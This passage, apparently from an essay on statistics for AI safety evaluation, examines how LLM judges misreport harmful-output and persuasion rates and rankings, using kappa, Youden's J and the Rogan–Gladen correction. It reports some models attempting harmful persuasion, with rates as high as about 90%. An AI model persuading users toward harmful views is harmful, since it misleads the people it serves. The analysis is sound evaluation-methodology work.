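A perfect score on benign opinions, such as which food tastes best, raises the overall figure. On harmful statements, which matter most for safety, the judge's kappa was only 0.55. The researchers agreed with one another much better on these statements, at 0.76, so the task itself does not explain the judge's lower score. On benign facts, by contrast, the researchers barely agreed with one another, so their majority vote is a weak standard for evaluating the judge.

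Kowal and colleagues do not state how many messages the researchers labelled, but the published figures imply a minimum. The smallest samples that match the rounded agreement, kappa and F1 are 19 messages on benign facts, 21 on controversial statements and 22 on harmful ones. Matching the overall figures as well takes at least 79 messages in total, although a larger sample could also match them. If there were 80 messages, the University of York formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.83 for the overall kappa, which covers three Landis–Koch labels. If 22 of the messages were harmful, the interval for that category would be about 0.20 to 0.90.

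The sample also differs from the conversations behind the published rates. Most messages were attempts, so Kowal and colleagues tried to include one attempt and one non-attempt for each combination of model, turn and topic. They left out refusals, which they considered too easy to label. All the sampled messages came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, although the study compares many more models, and none concerned conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI. Undermining human control has since become one of the two headline results in *APE*, a version of the test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations.

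### From 2% to 11.6%

A balanced sample can mislead readers about how a judge will perform elsewhere. For example, suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (a sensitivity, or recall, of 0.90) and passes 90% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.90). The next table applies this judge to two sets of 1,000 outputs.

| | Half harmful | 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Harmful but passed | 50 | 2 |
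| Harmless but flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Harmless and passed | 450 | 882 |
| Rate the judge reports | 50% | 11.6% |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

In the second set, the judge flags 18 + 98 = 116 outputs, so it reports a rate of 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. Only 18 of the 116 flagged outputs are harmful.

In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second set, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.116 + 0.98 × 0.884 = 0.869, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) = 0.24. Kappa is lower in the second set because one label dominates, as in the mental health benchmark.

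In the balanced set, both classes have an F1 of 900 / 1,000 = 0.90, so weighted F1 is 0.90 too. In the second set, F1 is (2 × 18) / (20 + 116) = 0.265 for harmful outputs and (2 × 882) / (980 + 884) = 0.946 for harmless ones. Weighted F1 is 0.02 × 0.265 + 0.98 × 0.946 = 0.93, because the harmless class has almost all the weight.

The judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Someone who validated it on the balanced sample would call its kappa "substantial" and might then publish a harmful-output rate of 11.6%. A weighted F1 calculated on the real mix of outputs would look even more reassuring.

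The reported rate in the balanced set equals the true rate only because the 50 false alarms cancel the 50 misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates rates below a certain point and understates rates above it. That point is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which is 0.10 / 0.20 = 50% here. In the paper's example, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, so it overstates a model's accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

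### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true rate and p the reported rate. The judge flags a share of the harmful outputs equal to its sensitivity and a share of the harmless ones equal to 1 minus its specificity:

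p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.02, the true rate of 2%.

The correction works perfectly here because the error rates are known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from human labels, and at low rates a small mistake in the specificity matters a great deal:

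| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.8% |

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. When the true rate is low and the judge has labelled a very large number of outputs, the margin of error is roughly

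1.96 × (1 − θ) × √[specificity × (1 − specificity) / m] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where m is the number of harmless outputs with human labels. With 100 of them, the margin is about 7 percentage points, which is useless for a rate of 2%. A margin of one point would require about 5,200. People could get the same margin by labelling about 750 randomly chosen outputs and ignoring the judge altogether.

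Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than using the same number of human labels directly. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 does better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. This is a problem for safety evaluations, because researchers most want an automated judge for rare behaviours, where correcting the judge is least efficient.

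Other researchers have started to use the correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges, along with the sampling error of its estimates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. Measured against human labels for 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 = 0.871 and its specificity was 91/94 = 0.968. The researchers used both figures to correct rates across 65,704 pairs. For their confidence intervals, they allowed for the uncertainty in both figures and resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs. They set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%, the judge's false-alarm rate.

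Two other studies show where the method fails:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products and films that a language model recommended were really in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. With a reported rate of zero, the formula can only give zero or a negative number, so it cannot recover defects that the judge missed completely.

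### When equal errors leave a ranking intact

Many evaluations are more concerned with which model does better than with exact rates. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, the order usually survives. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show this by subtracting one model's reported rate from another's. The false alarms common to both cancel, which leaves

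difference in reported rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

The multiplier is called Youden's J. As long as it is above zero, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher expected reported rate, but the gap is smaller. With J at 0.80, true rates of 2% and 4% become reported rates of 11.6% and 13.2%, from which a reader would not guess that one model is harmful twice as often as the other.

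On a balanced sample, J equals kappa. On an unbalanced one, they can favour different judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Judge A preserves more of the true difference between models, but judge B has the higher F1 and kappa. On the Landis–Koch scale, judge A's agreement with human raters is "fair" and judge B's is "moderate".

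Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is better for comparing models, which is true for very large benchmarks. But judge A also flags more responses, which makes its reported rates noisier. At the rates in this example, the expected gap between two models, divided by its sampling error, is only about 1% larger with judge A. A researcher with a few hundred responses per model would gain almost nothing by switching to it.

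### When different errors reverse it

The order can change if one model's outputs are harder for the judge to label than another's. For example, model A might often discuss dangerous topics in a harmless way, such as by explaining how to recognise a scam, and the judge might sometimes wrongly label these outputs harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 2% | 4% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
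| Judge's specificity | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Reported harmful rate | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Agreement on these outputs | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Kappa on a balanced sample | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Model A is harmful in 2% of its outputs and model B in 4%, but the judge reports a higher rate for model A because its extra false alarms on that model outweigh the true difference of two percentage points. The judge agrees with people on more than 95% of each model's outputs, and on a balanced sample the kappa for each model is "almost perfect". A single kappa calculated from both models' outputs together would not show that the judge raises more false alarms on model A.

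Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data, although with much weaker judges. Two AI judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges' marks gave Gemma the lower accuracy.

| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
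|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Difference the judge reported | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models made the result worse, because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, which enlarges any mismatch. Using separate error rates avoided a wrong estimate that looked precise, but the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide or more.

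PPI++ starts from the human labels for one model and uses the judge only to adjust them, with less weight on the judge when it is inaccurate. It got the direction of the difference right but greatly overstated its size. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals, before using shared error rates. This check can still miss a problem. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead.

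Lee and colleagues argue that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the validation sample and the test set. This is true if the judge's error rates stay the same. But a new model with an unfamiliar style can also change those error rates, and human labels for older models would not reveal the change.

### Which persuasion rates can be trusted

The judge in the persuasion study may make more errors on some models than on others. In a separate check, Kowal and colleagues told models either to persuade or not to, then tested whether the judge could tell which instruction a model had received. The judge was right 86% of the time for GPT-4o and 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that gap may come from Llama failing to follow the instruction, in which case the judge was correct about what Llama wrote. The human validation could have settled this, but Kowal and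 colleagues report its results by topic, not by model.

Judge errors probably matter least for models that refuse outright, since the test counts refusals separately. They matter more for models like Qwen3 32B, which often replied without refusing or persuading. In one conversation about manipulating children online, it argued that people should learn how predators operate to protect others. The judge labelled this as no attempt to persuade, which seems right, but such replies are easy to misread.

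Judge error doesn't explain the largest differences between models. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), reports attempt rates on harmful statements near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting. If Gemini's true rate were only 10%, the judge would have to mislabel at least 89% of the messages that made no attempt to persuade in order to report 90%. Nothing in the validation suggests errors on that scale. The test conditions are a bigger source of uncertainty, because Gemini's rate fell to about 25% at the high reasoning setting.

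Inspect Evals ran its version in March 2026 and reported attempt rates on harmful statements of 10% for GPT-4.1, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0% for o4-mini. With 100 statements per model, the gap between the first two is seven messages, and a few errors that affected one model more than the other could remove it. The original validation supports the claim that some models attempt harmful persuasion far more often than others, but it is too weak to rank models whose rates differ by a few points.

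### A study that dropped its three-level scores

A judge's average score can be as misleading as its reported rate. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied prompts that only occasionally lead a model to answer unsafely. They collected five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and then 150 new responses to each. GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses.

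To validate the judge, one author scored 200 responses without seeing its labels. A score of 0 means unsafe, 1 means safe, and 0.5 is in between.

| | Human: 0 | Human: 0.5 | Human: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 0 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| Judge: 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 17 | 77 |
| Judge: 1 | 15 | 4 | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 86 | 10 | 104 | 200 |

The two gave the same score to 98 responses, or 49%. Kappa was 0.240, which is "fair", and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.448, which is "moderate". The weighted figure is higher because 81 of the 102 disagreements were only half a point.

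Most of those half-point disagreements ran in the same direction, so they added up. The judge's mean score was 0.693 and the human's was 0.545, which made the models look considerably safer under the judge. The main cause was the judge's "non-refusal" label, which counts as 0.5. The judge gave this label to 77 responses, and the human scored 57 of them 0. Weighted kappa treats each of these as a near miss, but together they raised the judge's mean by 0.14, almost the whole gap.

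Broadwater and Broadwater therefore used the judge only to separate failures from non-failures. Human scores of 0 and 0.5 counted as failures, as did the judge's "harmful" and "non-refusal" labels. The judge's "gibberish" label, which is in the 0 row of the table, counted as a non-failure unless the response also contained harmful material. The 57 non-refusals that the human had scored 0 then became agreements. Observed agreement rose to 80.0% and kappa to 0.598, with 81.1% precision and 76.0% recall. They sensibly chose the two-level version because of how they would use the labels, not just because its kappa was higher.

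The two-level labels still do not validate the failure rates. With five responses per prompt, the judge flagged 7.50% of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses and 0.63% of Gemma 3n E4B's as unsafe. In the validation sample, it wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered safe (16%). If it had made this error as often on the two models' responses, it would have reported higher rates for both. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore gives impossible values of −15% for Qwen and −26% for Gemma.

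This is because the 200 responses were not typical. The judge flagged 45% of them, compared with about 4% of all responses. A different correction assumes that flagged and passed responses are as likely to be failures in the full set as in the sample, where 81% of flagged responses and 21% of passed ones were failures by the human's scores. This puts the true rates at about 25% for Qwen and 21% for Gemma. The same 200 labels give very different estimates, depending on which of the judge's error rates stays the same in the full set. Human labels for a random sample of each model's passed responses would show how many failures the judge misses.

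False alarms could also affect the study's main purpose, which was to find risky prompts. For Qwen, 4,923 prompts had no failure in their first five responses, and 790 of these (16.0%) had at least one flagged response among the next 150. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, and these errors were spread evenly, about 14% of prompts with no real failures would also be flagged at least once. The errors probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower that figure. People could check how many of the 790 prompts had real failures by reading their flagged responses.
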